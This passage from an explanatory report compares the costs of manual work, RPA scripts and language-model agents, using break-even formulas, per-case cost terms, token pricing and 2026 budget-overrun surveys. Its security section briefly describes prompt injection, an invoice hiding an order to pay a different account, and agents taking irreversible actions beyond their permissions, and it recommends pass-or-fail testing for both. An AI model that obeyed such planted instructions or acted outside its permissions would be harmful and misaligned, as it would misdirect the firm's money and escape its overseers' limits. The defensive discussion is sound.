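*Intelligent Process Automation* (Afonso, 2025) reports costs for a smaller case. EDP Comercial, a Portuguese energy supplier, paid a provider €17.39 an hour to check invoices from the operators of car-charging stations. Each invoice took nine minutes to check, which cost €2.61. EDP's staff spent about two more minutes finding each document in the inbox and forwarding it, which added roughly €0.79, or 30%. The provider processed only about 90% of documents correctly, so the billing team also had to double-check its work.

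### The break-even volume

Automation usually replaces a cost that the firm pays for every case with one that it pays mostly in advance, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the number of cases. Let m be the manual cost per case, c the automated cost per case, F the fixed cost of the automation over some period, and N the number of cases in that period. Doing the work by hand costs mN, and automating it costs F + cN. The two are equal when mN = F + cN, which gives:

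N = F ÷ (m − c)

Above this volume, automation is cheaper. If c is as high as m, it never pays, however many cases there are.

An ordinary invoice takes the clerk five minutes, so m is $3.33. Over three years, the RPA script costs $4,000 to set up and $3,000 to run, whatever the number of invoices, so F is $7,000. Suppose the clerk also spends half a minute looking over each payment the script makes, which the earlier calculation left out. Then c is $0.33, and:

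N = 7,000 ÷ (3.33 − 0.33) = 2,333 invoices over three years, or 778 a year

The firm expects 1,800 ordinary invoices a year, or 5,400 over the three years, so the script pays for itself. But if frequent screen changes raised the running cost from $1,000 to $4,000 a year, F would be $16,000 and the break-even volume would be 5,333 invoices, just below the number the firm expects.

An estimate of F can easily leave something out. After the outsourcing arrangement, EDP automated its invoice checking with a combination of RPA and a language model. Afonso puts the manual cost at €4,569 a year for 1,260 documents and the running cost of the new system at €923, of which only about €10 is for the model. That saves about €3,650 a year, but the figure excludes the work of building the system, as well as the RPA licences, databases and virtual machines, which the company already had. An EDP employee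 costs about €45,000 a year, so one month of an employee's development time would use up the first year's saving.

With more than one form of automation, there is more than one break-even point. Wang, Huang and Chiu (2025), in *Robotic Process Automation and Enterprise Systems*, built a mathematical model of the total cost of RPA, of enterprise systems (the central software in which a company keeps its accounts, orders and stock) and of manual work. Any of the three can be cheapest, depending on the number of transactions and the complexity of the process. The invoice example shows how this can happen. Suppose an electronic link between the firm's central system and its suppliers costs $30,000 over three years and almost nothing per invoice:

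| Ordinary invoices over three years | By hand | RPA script | Electronic link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | $5,000 | $7,500 | $30,000 |
| 5,400 | $18,000 | $8,800 | $30,000 |
| 100,000 | $333,300 | $40,300 | $30,000 |

The link becomes cheaper than the script at 69,000 invoices. Complexity changes these break-even points because extra rules raise F and extra checking raises c. If the script cost $12,000 to set up and each payment needed two minutes of checking, the script would break even at 7,500 invoices, so this firm should leave the work with the clerk.

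### RPA compared with language-model agents

The same reasoning applies to choosing between RPA and an AI agent, which is usually quicker to set up but costs more per case. Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, tested this in September 2025 on three practice tasks from a website that RPA developers use. They built each automation once with UiPath, a common RPA product, and once by writing instructions for Anthropic's Computer Use agent, which works from screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

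In the first task, the software had to copy employee data from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields moved after every entry. In the second, it had to watch a made-up share price on a web page and notify the user when the price fell below $70. In the third, it had to read the ID and due date of four invoices from a table, open an image of each invoice, and copy its number, date, company and total into a file. The researchers measured the running time, the number of successful runs and the time needed to get a first successful run.

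| Task | RPA run | Agent run | RPA successes | Agent successes | Building RPA | Instructing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving form | 140 s | did not finish | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 40 min | – |
| Share price | 54 s | 110 s | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 38 min | 10 min |
| Four invoices | 20 s | 203 s | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 240 min | 15 min |

RPA was clearly faster. It also failed less often, but with ten runs each, the difference was not statistically significant. On the first task, the agent found the right fields even when they moved, but the application around it froze. On the invoices, the agent sometimes opened a spreadsheet program for no reason, and those runs usually failed.

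The building times are the weakest measurement. One developer built each automation once, and the times were measured partly with a stopwatch. The 240 minutes for the invoices included about an hour learning to use text recognition and another hour correcting a formatting mistake. The researchers note that the same task takes about an hour in video tutorials. They also tested only one product of each kind, the agent was still a trial version, and they had shortened the invoice task to suit the agent. One of the three researchers worked at Pointee, a company that helped with the research.

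Each agent run on the four invoices cost about $0.28. If a developer costs $60 an hour, the extra 225 minutes needed to build the RPA version cost $225, so on model cost alone the agent would be cheaper for about the first 800 runs. But four runs in ten failed. If a clerk takes five minutes to fix each failure, that adds $1.33 per run, nearly five times the model cost, and RPA becomes cheaper after about 140 runs. If the RPA version takes only an hour to build, it becomes cheaper after about 28 runs. This calculation fits the suggestion by Průcha and colleagues that agents could be attractive for small automations that run infrequently.

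Newer models should fail less often. The clinic test by Schulz and colleagues, in which RPA also did better, appeared a year later but still used a small model from 2025. The agent missed 7% of the reports it should have collected in the first round and none a week later, with the same patients. The RPA script found every report both times. Neither study changed the screens after the automation was built, so neither tested how much an agent saves on repairs, which could be its main advantage.

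An AI agent can type commands and write short programs instead of clicking through screens. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared such agents with agents that work in a web browser. On three of the four models tested, the two kinds of agent had success rates within about a percentage point of each other, and the agents that typed commands cost less. Tests of agents that click through screens may therefore overstate the cost of giving such work to AI.

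### Conventional software written by AI

AI also lowers the cost of the options that do not use it. A coding agent (an AI agent that writes and tests software) can produce the invoice script once, and the script then runs with no model cost.

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much replacing an AI agent with mostly fixed programs can save. An agent first carried out three kinds of everyday task in a simulated set of phone apps, such as moving an alarm or deleting songs released before a given year. A second agent read the records of the successful runs and wrote a program for each kind of task. The programs succeeded on all 30 new cases and the original agent on 29. A typical run of a program cost 98 times less and was 76 times faster. The program for deleting songs never called a model,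 and the other two called one once or twice per run to choose from a short list.

Their break-even formula is the one above, with the agent's cost in place of the clerk's. Collecting the records and writing the song program cost $0.126, and each run saved $0.0041, so the program paid for itself after 31 runs. The other two programs broke even after 41 and 50 runs. These figures include only model costs. If a programmer spent an hour checking the song program, at $60, the break-even point would rise to about 14,600 runs, because the agent cost less than half a cent per run. For work this cheap, speed and predictable results may be better reasons than savings to use a fixed program.

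The programs also need enough examples. When the second agent saw only one earlier run, the alarm program handled four of ten new cases and the song program handled two, because the agent had treated details of that run as fixed rules. With three examples, both programs handled all ten. The new cases used the same kinds of request as the earlier ones, so the test does not show how the programs would handle an unfamiliar request.

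In *Agentic Compilation*, Chundru (2026) used a single model call, costing $0.002 to $0.092, to write a fixed workflow for a web page. Chundru, who works at the software company Selfotix, calculated that an agent doing a five-step task 500 times would cost $150, or $15 if it could reuse most of what it had already read, but did not measure these costs. The model produced a usable workflow in 80% to 94% of attempts, depending on the task, and the design has a person review each workflow before it runs.

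In an earlier test, *MacroBench*, Kim and Kim (2025) found that models wrote working browser scripts for 91.7% of simple tasks but none of the complex workflows, and that no model's code met professional standards. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and the multi-step programs of García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that the result for complex workflows is out of date. Code quality still matters, because somebody will have to repair the script when a screen changes.

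*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. The share was 41% in technology companies and below 20% in insurance and the public sector. These figures cover only organisations that already used AI regularly. They do not show whether building was cheaper than buying, which also depends on who maintains the program in later years.

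For the invoices, suppose a coding agent cut the cost of setting up the script from $4,000 to $1,000. The fixed cost over three years would fall from $7,000 to $4,000, and the break-even volume from 2,333 invoices to 1,333. The firm would still pay $3,000 for licences, hosting and repairs. A quote for conventional software or RPA from two or three years ago may therefore be much too high, and a firm that compares an AI agent with that quote will overestimate what the AI agent saves.

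## Costing an AI system over its life

At the energy supplier EDP, the model accounted for only about €10 of the €923 a year that the new invoice system cost to run. A firm that looks only at the price of the model can badly underestimate the cost of an AI system. Much of that cost is the time people spend connecting the system to the firm's data, testing it, checking its work, handling the cases it cannot finish, and adjusting it when something changes.

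### Connecting and testing the system

Before an AI agent can process an invoice, it needs access to the mailbox, the orders and the accounting system, with limits on what it may change. Setting this up can take days if every system has an official interface, and much longer if one of them is old. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 wrote their own agent software, partly because ready-made frameworks did not fit their company's systems and data. In five cases, old systems and their security and compliance rules limited what the agent could do or where the team could use it. A firm can therefore pay to connect an agent to its systems and still automate fewer cases than it planned.

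The documents an AI agent uses also need regular maintenance. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website crashed after an AI agent took inaccurate advice from an old wiki. An experienced employee might have known which pages to ignore, but when an agent uses them, somebody has to keep finding and removing the outdated ones.

The firm also needs a test set of past cases with the correct results, such as those marked for the quality baseline. If the clerk takes 15 minutes to find and mark each of 100 old invoices, the set takes 25 hours and costs $1,000. It costs more in regulated fields such as insurance, where public data is scarce and experts have to put the cases together. Three-quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no such set and relied on live comparisons, monitoring and users' feedback. That is cheaper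 at first, but it leaves users to find the errors and gives the team no quick way to tell whether a new model is worse than the old one.

Each test case should run several times, because an agent may handle an invoice correctly once and fail on the same invoice the next day. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) recommends reporting the chance that several runs in a row all succeed. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.9⁴, or 66%.

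Ali and colleagues base their advice on a global bank's comparison of ten agent platforms. A panel scored the platforms after watching the suppliers' demonstrations, and took the cost and speed figures from the suppliers. Ali and colleagues suspect the panel was largely rating the presentations, because the scores for nine supposedly separate abilities were so closely correlated. A buyer will get a better estimate by running its own cases and recording what each one costs.

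### The cost per case

Once the system is running, the average cost of a case is:

C = m + r·w + (1 − s)·h + e·L

The terms are:

- m, the model cost: what the firm pays to run the model on an average case, including failed attempts. (In the break-even formula, m was the manual cost. The C here takes the place of the c there.)
- r, the share of cases that a person checks.
- w, the cost of one check.
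- s, the share of cases that the system completes without a person having to take over. A case that someone only checks still counts as completed.
- h, the cost of an escalated case, including the time a person needs to work out what the system has already done.
- e, the share of cases with an error that gets past the checks.
- L, the average loss per error.

The per-case cost C excludes set-up and other fixed costs. If these total F over N cases, the full cost per case is C + F ÷ N.

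Failed attempts can make up a large part of m. In a test by Průcha and colleagues, an agent run on four invoices cost 28 cents, and six runs in ten succeeded. If the firm repeats a run until it succeeds, the average model cost is 28 ÷ 0.6, or about 47 cents. Ali and colleagues call this the cost of a pass. If a clerk fixes the failures instead, m stays at 28 cents and the clerk's time is counted in h.

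The terms also depend on each other. More checking raises r and should lower e, unless the checkers skim. An agent that escalates whenever it is unsure makes fewer errors but leaves more work for people. The same trade-off exists in models. On a test of factual knowledge, Meta's small model Muse Ember declined to answer 64% of the questions. This kept its hallucination rate, which measures how often it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know, at half that of a similar model from Anthropic. In a business process, many of those refusals would become escalations. A supplier's claim that its agent completes 90% of cases therefore means little without the error rate.

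The term that matters most depends on the work. The table uses made-up but plausible figures for two tasks. One is sorting an incoming e-mail, which takes a clerk a minute or two at $40 an hour. The other is reviewing a large supply contract, which a lawyer does at $100 an hour.

| Cost per case | Sorting an e-mail | Reviewing a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Model, m | $0.01 | $7 |
| Checking, r·w | 2% × $0.67 = $0.01 | 80% × $200 = $160 |
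| Escalation, (1 − s)·h | 5% × $2 = $0.10 | 20% × $600 = $120 |
| Errors, e·L | 1% × $2 = $0.02 | 1% × $100,000 = $1,000 |

For the e-mails, the largest cost is having people handle the few messages the system hands back. Checking more than one e-mail in 67, at 67 cents a check, would also cost more than the model does. If nobody checks the output and the system escalates almost nothing, as when it processes millions of records overnight, the model is nearly the whole cost.

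For the contract, errors cost more than everything else together, and the model is only a small part of the total. A better model that cost ten times as much would pay for itself if it cut the error rate from 1% to 0.9%. Ali and colleagues hypothesize that, similarly, oversight and expected losses from errors are often the largest costs in financial services.

e·L is also the hardest term to estimate. As with the baseline, a small sample can miss rare errors. If a test of 100 contracts finds no errors, the expected loss could still be anywhere from almost nothing to about $3,000 per contract (3% of $100,000). A larger test would narrow the range, but a firm that reviews 20 contracts a year may not have enough past contracts to test. It may do better to reduce L, for example by having a lawyer read the liability clauses in every contract.

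### Why the model cost is hard to forecast

Models usually charge per token, and the number of tokens varies from case to case. An agent works in steps, such as opening an e-mail or looking up an order. At each step, the model typically reads the instructions and everything that has happened so far again. If the agent starts with a tokens of text and each step adds b more, then over n steps the model reads:

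Tokens read = n·a + b·n·(n − 1) ÷ 2

Suppose the agent processes 5,000 tokens in its first step and 2,000 more in each step than in the one before. An ordinary invoice that takes five steps uses 45,000 tokens. An exception that takes 20 steps uses 480,000, so four times as many steps cost nearly eleven times as much. If the firm tests only ordinary invoices, its cost forecast will be far too low.

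Caching reduces this cost because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. For Muse Ember, the price falls from $0.10 to $0.004 per million tokens. If all the repeated text qualified for the lower price, the input for the 20-step invoice would cost 0.6 cents instead of 4.8. The saving depends on how developers build the agent, because a small change near the start of the text can make everything after it count as new.

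Agents can also get stuck repeating the same failed step. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an agent at the software company Maxio that wasted that amount in a single weekend. A spending limit per case would contain such a failure and send the case to a person. The firm should also forecast costs from the whole distribution of test cases, since a few very long runs can account for much of the bill.

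A forecast over several years depends on how fast prices fall and how fast use grows. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reports that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth in August 2026 of what it had cost a year earlier. But use is growing faster than prices are falling. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. At half the price and 5.5 times the tokens, the bill would be 2.75 times as large.

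Part of the growth comes from people giving AI more work, and part from newer models and agents using more tokens on the same work. Some firms also rewarded employees for using more tokens. Dobson (2026), in *Employers cut back on AI as costs soar*, reports that Meta shut down an internal leaderboard as wasteful after the 85,000 employees on it used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

The model cost of a single process, such as invoice handling, is easier to predict than that of a whole company, because the number of invoices does not rise when tokens get cheaper. This cost should fall over time if the firm switches to cheaper models, which it will need to test.

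### Prices of similar models

The price per token is a poor guide to what a task will cost. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs each one through the same set of tasks, gives it a score called the Intelligence Index, and calculates the average cost per task. The figures below come from two of the company's pages, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026) and *Meta* (2026), which covers Meta's models. All are for the highest effort setting, except those for GLM-5.3-Flash, for which the source gives no effort setting.

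| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28 | $0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | $0.60 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | $2.39 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 |

Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same score and the same prices for input and output tokens, but Haiku costs almost three times as much per task. The difference must come from how many tokens each model uses and how many of those tokens qualify for a discount. Muse Spark 1.3 scores one point higher than Ember and costs 17 times as much.

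Two models with equal scores may not be equally good at a particular job. Ember did better than Haiku on one coding test and worse on another. On AutomationBench-AA, it matched Muse Wonder, which costs about 50 times as much. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends Ember for work that agents repeat all day, such as extracting data and reading long documents. Processing invoices fits that description, but Meta is selling the model, so the firm would learn more from its own test set.

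The price differences between models matter less once staff time is counted. The 27-cent difference between Ember and Haiku equals the cost of 24 seconds of the clerk's time. Muse Wonder costs $6.81 more per task than Ember, which would be worth paying if it saved more than about ten minutes of checking and correcting per case. It can't save that much on ordinary invoices, which take the clerk only five minutes each.

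### Paying by token, by seat or by resolved case

A firm that buys model access directly usually pays per token. Muse Ember costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. In September 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 cost $1.25 and $4.25, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The firm pays only for what it uses, but it bears all the risk of extra costs from long cases, retries and careless use.

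With per-seat pricing, the firm pays a fixed monthly fee for each employee who has access. It knows the bill in advance, which suits assistants that staff use for many small tasks. At a fee of, say, $30 a month, the clerk who handles 200 invoices a month would cost the firm 15 cents an invoice. If the firm bought ten seats and only the clerk used one, the cost would be $1.50 an invoice. The model cost per case therefore depends mainly on how many of the seats are used.

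Some suppliers charge by resolved case. If the price is $1 and the agent completes 80% of cases, the firm pays an average of 80 cents per case instead of m, and still pays for the escalations. The supplier takes on the risk of long cases and failed attempts, and in return includes its margin in the price. At $1 a case, the price would be seven times Ember's cost for an average task in the index. The definition of "resolved" is critical because a customer who gives up may count as resolved, and the supplier earns the same for a wrong answer that nobody questions. The firm should at least insist that a case reopened within, say, 30 days is free.

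Finance departments could forecast the cost of annual licences and seats fairly well, as PYMNTS's *Finance Teams Are Done Flying Blind on AI Costs* (2026) points out, but token pricing has made budgets much less certain. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub increasingly bill for actual use, according to Itdaily's news article *KPMG*. Spending per person can far exceed the price of a typical software licence. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, cites research by Ramp, which sells software for controlling such spending, that put the heaviest-using businesses' spending at around $7,500 per employee a month.

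### Monitoring, security and compliance

After the launch, somebody has to monitor the error rate, the escalations and the bill. This takes little time for a small system, but it can still be a large share of the cost. One hour a month from a programmer at $60 an hour comes to $720 a year, more than a third of the $2,000 the invoice agent costs to run. The firm also has to record what the agent did at each step, because it needs those records to investigate errors and calculate the cost of a case.

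Large companies may not know how many AI agents they have. PPC Land (2026) reports an account from the software company Dataiku about a client whose chief information officer expected an audit to find about 40 agents. It found more than 400. Each could be running up charges and using company data with no one responsible for it.

Security adds set-up and running costs. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. The teams they interviewed signed contracts that stop model providers from training on their data, gave agents the same access rights as the employees they worked for, or limited agents to reading records. These measures can also reduce the benefit. If an agent may only prepare payments, the clerk must approve every one, so r rises to 100%.

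Unlike a fixed script, an agent that reads outside documents might also obey instructions hidden in them, such as an order in an invoice to pay a different account. Ali and colleagues recommend testing for such attacks on a pass-or-fail basis, so that a low price cannot make up for a failure. They would also fail an agent that takes any irreversible action outside its permissions. A bank might spend more on tests, audit records and approvals than on building the agent. A firm that uses an agent only to summarise its own meeting notes needs far fewer of these controls.

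### New model versions and shutting down

Conventional software can stay the same for years, but AI models change every few months. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, released in August 2026, was the company's third release in four months. Even a better model can cause problems, because developers have adjusted the agent's instructions and tests to the old model's behavior. Pan and colleagues found that new models could break working agents, and that one team had to keep an old model running alongside the new one. Teams that had trained a model on their own data also faced the cost of repeating the training for each new version.

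The firm therefore has to run its test set again before it switches. Running 100 invoices five times each, at 14 cents per run for the model, costs $70. If the clerk has to read all 500 results, at two minutes each, that adds 17 hours, or nearly $700. For invoices, a program can compare most results with the correct ones. Replies about parental leave are harder to check this way, so upgrades cost more in such work.

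An upgrade can also change the running cost. In July, Artificial Analysis estimated that Muse Spark 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task and ranked it among the cheapest models at its level (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reported better performance at a higher cost per task, and by September version 1.3 cost $0.55 per task, at unchanged token prices. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test, but a budget based on the July figure would probably have been too low. A firm doesn't have to accept every upgrade. If the July model was good enough for processing invoices, the firm could keep it until a cheaper one appeared or the provider withdrew it.

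Few budgets include the cost of shutting the system down, although this is a realistic outcome. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027. A company that cancels has to withdraw the agent's access rights, export and keep the records it needs, end contracts early, and give the work back to people. Giving the work back can be the most expensive step if the clerk who used to do it has left and nobody remembers how to handle an exception. Keeping written instructions and having an employee still process some invoices by hand are inexpensive ways to reduce this risk.

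Early cancellation also leaves less time to recover the set-up cost. The invoice agent costs $10,000 to set up and brings in a net $6,000 a year, so a firm that shuts it down after one year loses $4,000 before paying for the shutdown. A firm that sees a sizeable chance of early cancellation should include that chance in its estimate and not assume that every system lasts three years.

### Budget overruns in 2026

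The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed between April and November 2025 said running costs were negligible compared with the cost of experts such as doctors and senior engineers, so they used the best models they could get. One exception was a team with so much work for its agent that a commercial model would have been too expensive. It trained an open model and ran it on computers the company already had. In the accompanying survey, 68% of agents took ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in.

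By mid-2026, running costs had become a common reason to delay or scale back AI agents. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) asked 2,145 senior leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million whether they had questioned, delayed or scaled back agents because expected costs began to outweigh the value. Of these leaders, 24% had narrowed or scaled back a deployment and 25% had delayed or paused one, a total of 49%. Another 22% had questioned the decision without changing anything, and 24% said costs and value were still in line.

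Only 35% could see all their AI running costs and actively monitored them, while 13% saw the costs only when the bill came. Just over half reviewed costs when approving AI projects, and 40% had budgets for usage or tokens.

Tinkoff and colleagues found a much lower figure in McKinsey's survey from about the same time. One in five respondents said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, ranging from 12% in retail and consumer goods to 25% in technology companies. By contrast, Kelly (2026), in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, reports that 89% of organisations surveyed by the data software company Cloudera had scaled back or redesigned AI plans because of token costs.

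These results differ partly because the surveys measured different things. A company with 50 agents that paused one would count towards KPMG's 49%, but its managers might well tell McKinsey that costs had not constrained them. KPMG's question also covers all expected costs, not only those of running the model. Cloudera counted any redesign, which could include a sensible switch to a cheaper model. KPMG and Cloudera both sell help with such problems. McKinsey's one in five is probably the best estimate of how many firms find costs a real constraint, though 60% of McKinsey's respondents expected to spend more on AI in the coming year.

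The constraint seems strongest in software development. Managers at Uber had encouraged engineers to use AI coding tools as much as possible and ranked the engineers by how much they used them. The company spent its whole 2026 budget for these tools in four months, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, was not surprised, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

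Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). For an employee who reached the limit every month, one tool would cost $18,000 a year, which is more than a quarter of the full cost of the clerk in the invoice example but a smaller share of a software engineer's.

Amazon's overruns had more to do with a lack of monitoring. TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026) summarises internal discussions seen by the *Financial Times*. One team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings. The project cost $1.8 million, which was 860% over budget and implies an original budget of about $190,000. Nobody noticed the overrun for five months, and the system failed. A financial auditing tool had about $541,000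 in unexpected costs, and a project to speed up deliveries had another $134,000.

In cheap, frequent work such as matching authors to listings, the model can be nearly the whole cost, and a small mistake is repeated across every record. Amazon's senior engineers said that similar mistakes in conventional software had been "trivially cheap". The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* notes that Amazon's cloud business sells tools that would have helped, including caching, discounts for work that can wait, and automatic routing to cheaper models. Amazon replied that these were small, isolated examples and did not reflect how its teams use AI. They are small compared with Amazon's total spending, but at most firms a bill nearly ten times the budget would end the project.

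Companies can reduce such costs quickly once they examine them. By August, Uber had four times as many employees using the most advanced AI tools, and its cost per token had fallen. Rogelberg attributes the drop to better caching, a different default model, tests of more efficient models, and showing engineers what their use cost per hour. Uber's chief technology officer wrote that costs had not risen with adoption, but did not say whether the company was using more or less computing than before.

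## Valuing the time saved and comparing the options

The invoice agent saves five minutes per invoice, or 200 hours a year. At $40 an hour, that comes to $8,000, but the firm still pays the clerk the same salary. The firm gains money only if it then spends less on labour or gets something of value from the 200 hours.

### When a saved hour is worth money

A saving is cashable if it lowers actual spending. Spending is easiest to cut when a contractor does the work, because the firm can book fewer hours. Those hours also tend to be expensive. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), UK government guidance on technology projects, puts the yearly cost of an average contractor in central government at three times that of an average civil servant.

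When automation saves employees' time, the kind of saving depends on how managers use that time. In an example from HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025), a new IT system lets ten staff process 150 customer queries an hour instead of 100. Spending does not fall, because the department still employs ten people. It could instead have kept to 100 queries an hour and cut the team to seven. HM Treasury describes the two kinds of saving as a choice between a smaller budget and more output.

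That choice is hard to make when the time comes in small pieces. If ten clerks each save 48 minutes of an eight-hour day, the total is one full job, but the firm can cut a job only if the other nine clerks can take over the tenth clerk's work. Severance pay also comes out of the first year's saving. The same UK guidance estimates that AI could save the civil service £6.3 billion a year, of which only £1.1 billion is cost reductions. The other £5.2 billion is productivity gains. (The guidance equates this with 5.2 million working hours, which would make an hour worth £1,000, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

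Even when the firm eliminates a job, it may not save the full $40 an hour. The clerk costs $66,000 a year, but $8,000 of that pays for space, equipment and supervision, and the firm still pays the rent until the lease ends.

An avoided hire can be worth as much as a cut job. If the firm has budgeted for a second clerk and the agent makes that clerk unnecessary, the firm saves the clerk's full cost. But a firm can easily claim that a project prevented a hire nobody had planned. The College of Policing's *Appendix*, a police guide to types of benefit, lists avoided costs as non-cash-releasing, along with time savings. A firm could be nearly as strict by counting an avoided hire only after the finance department has removed the post from the budget.

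If the firm uses the time to sell more, the benefit is the profit on the extra sales. A salesperson who wins another $10,000 order at a 20% margin adds $2,000 in profit. This works only if some customers would have bought earlier if staff had been free to call them.

The hour can also go to other work whose value the firm knows. Suppose the clerk spends it chasing overdue payments and recovers $60 that the firm would otherwise have written off. The hour is then worth $60, although it costs $40. If the clerk reorganises old files instead, the hour may be worth almost nothing. The UK government values resources at their opportunity cost, meaning the value of their next best use. The hourly wage is a reasonable estimate of this only when there is other useful work to do.

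Moving people to other work can look like a cashable saving in one team's accounts. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* reports that an AI system at the advice charity Citizens Advice Scotland cut yearly costs from £500,000 to under £30,000 and let advisers move from the contact centre to the front line. If the charity still pays those advisers, part of that reduction is a cost that has moved to another budget, and the gain from that part is the value of their front-line work.

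### How much a faster step speeds up the whole process

AI suppliers often report how much faster a single step becomes. If that step takes a share f of the total time and becomes k times faster, while everything else stays the same, then:

New time ÷ old time = (1 − f) + f ÷ k

If a step takes 30% of a process's time and becomes five times faster, the whole process takes 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76 of its original time, a saving of 24%. Making the step instantaneous would save only 30%.

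Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives a more extreme example, in which making a step that takes 20% of the time 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast. No further improvement to that step could take the process past 1.25 times its original speed. A buyer therefore needs to know what share of the total time a step takes before considering how fast the tool is. Doubling the speed of a step that takes 60% of the time saves as much time as eliminating one that takes 30%.

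The other steps may also change. Provost and Ipeirotis point out that automation often creates new work, such as checking what the AI has written, and that the cost of this work reduces the saving every year. If checking takes 10% of the original time, the 24% saving falls to 14%. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work in general, where the share of the work that is new rather than routine sets the limit.

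The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, but they often don't. If the warehouse and the purchasing department check an invoice at the same time, and the warehouse takes longer, speeding up the purchasing department saves labour but does not get the invoice paid sooner. Queues can also limit the time saved. If a clerk prepares 60 invoices a day but the manager can approve only 40, the other 20 have to wait. A later section describes research that measured such bottlenecks in software development.

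The order of the steps can also change the saving. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that the gain from automation depends on how tasks are arranged as well as on the share that AI can do. Suppose AI can do three of the six steps in a process, and a person needs two minutes to check its work before continuing. If the three steps are consecutive, one check may be enough. If they alternate with steps that people do, three checks are needed, taking six minutes in total. It may therefore be worth reordering the process before estimating what an AI system would save.

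### Quality, speed and risk

Labour is usually the largest benefit, but Ali and colleagues propose a fuller calculation of what an automated process is worth:

Net value = labour time saved + errors avoided + extra revenue − computing and tools − oversight − expected losses from wrong actions

They would measure every term in a pilot, because none of them can be read from a supplier's demonstration.

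If a company handles 2,400 invoices a year, and the share with mistakes falls from 3% to 2%, the improvement is worth $2,400 a year when each mistake costs $100 to correct. Some improvements have no money value, such as a better-written reply to a supplier who only wanted a payment date.

The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* values shorter waits similarly, multiplying the days saved by what a day is worth to someone waiting for, say, a passport. A government can count that benefit, but a firm can count only the part it receives itself. If the firm pays invoices after one day instead of nine, it may gain early-payment discounts or avoid late fees. Otherwise, paying eight days earlier costs it money, about $2,200 a year on $1 million of annual invoices at an interest rate of 10%.

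For risk, Huwyler recommends comparing the expected yearly loss before and after the change, which is the size of a loss multiplied by how often it happens in a year. Suppose a criminal tricks the firm into changing a supplier's bank details once every ten years, and the firm loses $200,000 each time. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. An AI agent that doubled the frequency would add $20,000 a year in costs, while one that halved it would bring a benefit of $10,000 a year. Few firms have used agents long enough to know these frequencies, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several different frequencies and see whether the decision changes.

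### Counting each benefit once

Double counting often happens when a firm lists the same improvement under two names. If the clerk's 200 hours go to chasing overdue payments, the firm can count the money recovered or the labour cost of the hours, but not both. Similarly, if the average time per invoice already includes time spent correcting mistakes, the cost per error should exclude that time.

Departments can also count the same saving twice. The IT department that builds an agent and the purchasing department that uses it may each report the same $8,000. HM Treasury wants each saving "scored once", after removing any overlap between organisations. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* suggests making one team of analysts responsible for all of a programme's benefits, which would work equally well in a company.

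Under HM Treasury's rules, a department cannot claim an efficiency saving for postponing a cost until next year, cancelling a service, or spending less because demand was lower than forecast. So if a firm buys less from its suppliers in the year after it launches an AI system, and they send fewer queries as a result, the firm should not count that drop as a saving from the system.

Costs may also need dividing. In another HM Treasury example, a department has to replace an insecure IT system and can buy either a basic replacement or a better one that also saves staff time. Only the difference in price counts against the staff time saved, since the department would have bought the basic replacement anyway.

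### An example: a supplier portal or an AI agent

Suppose a larger firm than the one in the invoice example receives 60,000 queries a year from suppliers, most of them about payment dates. Staff spend six minutes on each, at $40 an hour, which comes to $240,000. They get 2% of the answers wrong, and each mistake costs $25, which adds $30,000 and brings the yearly cost to $270,000.

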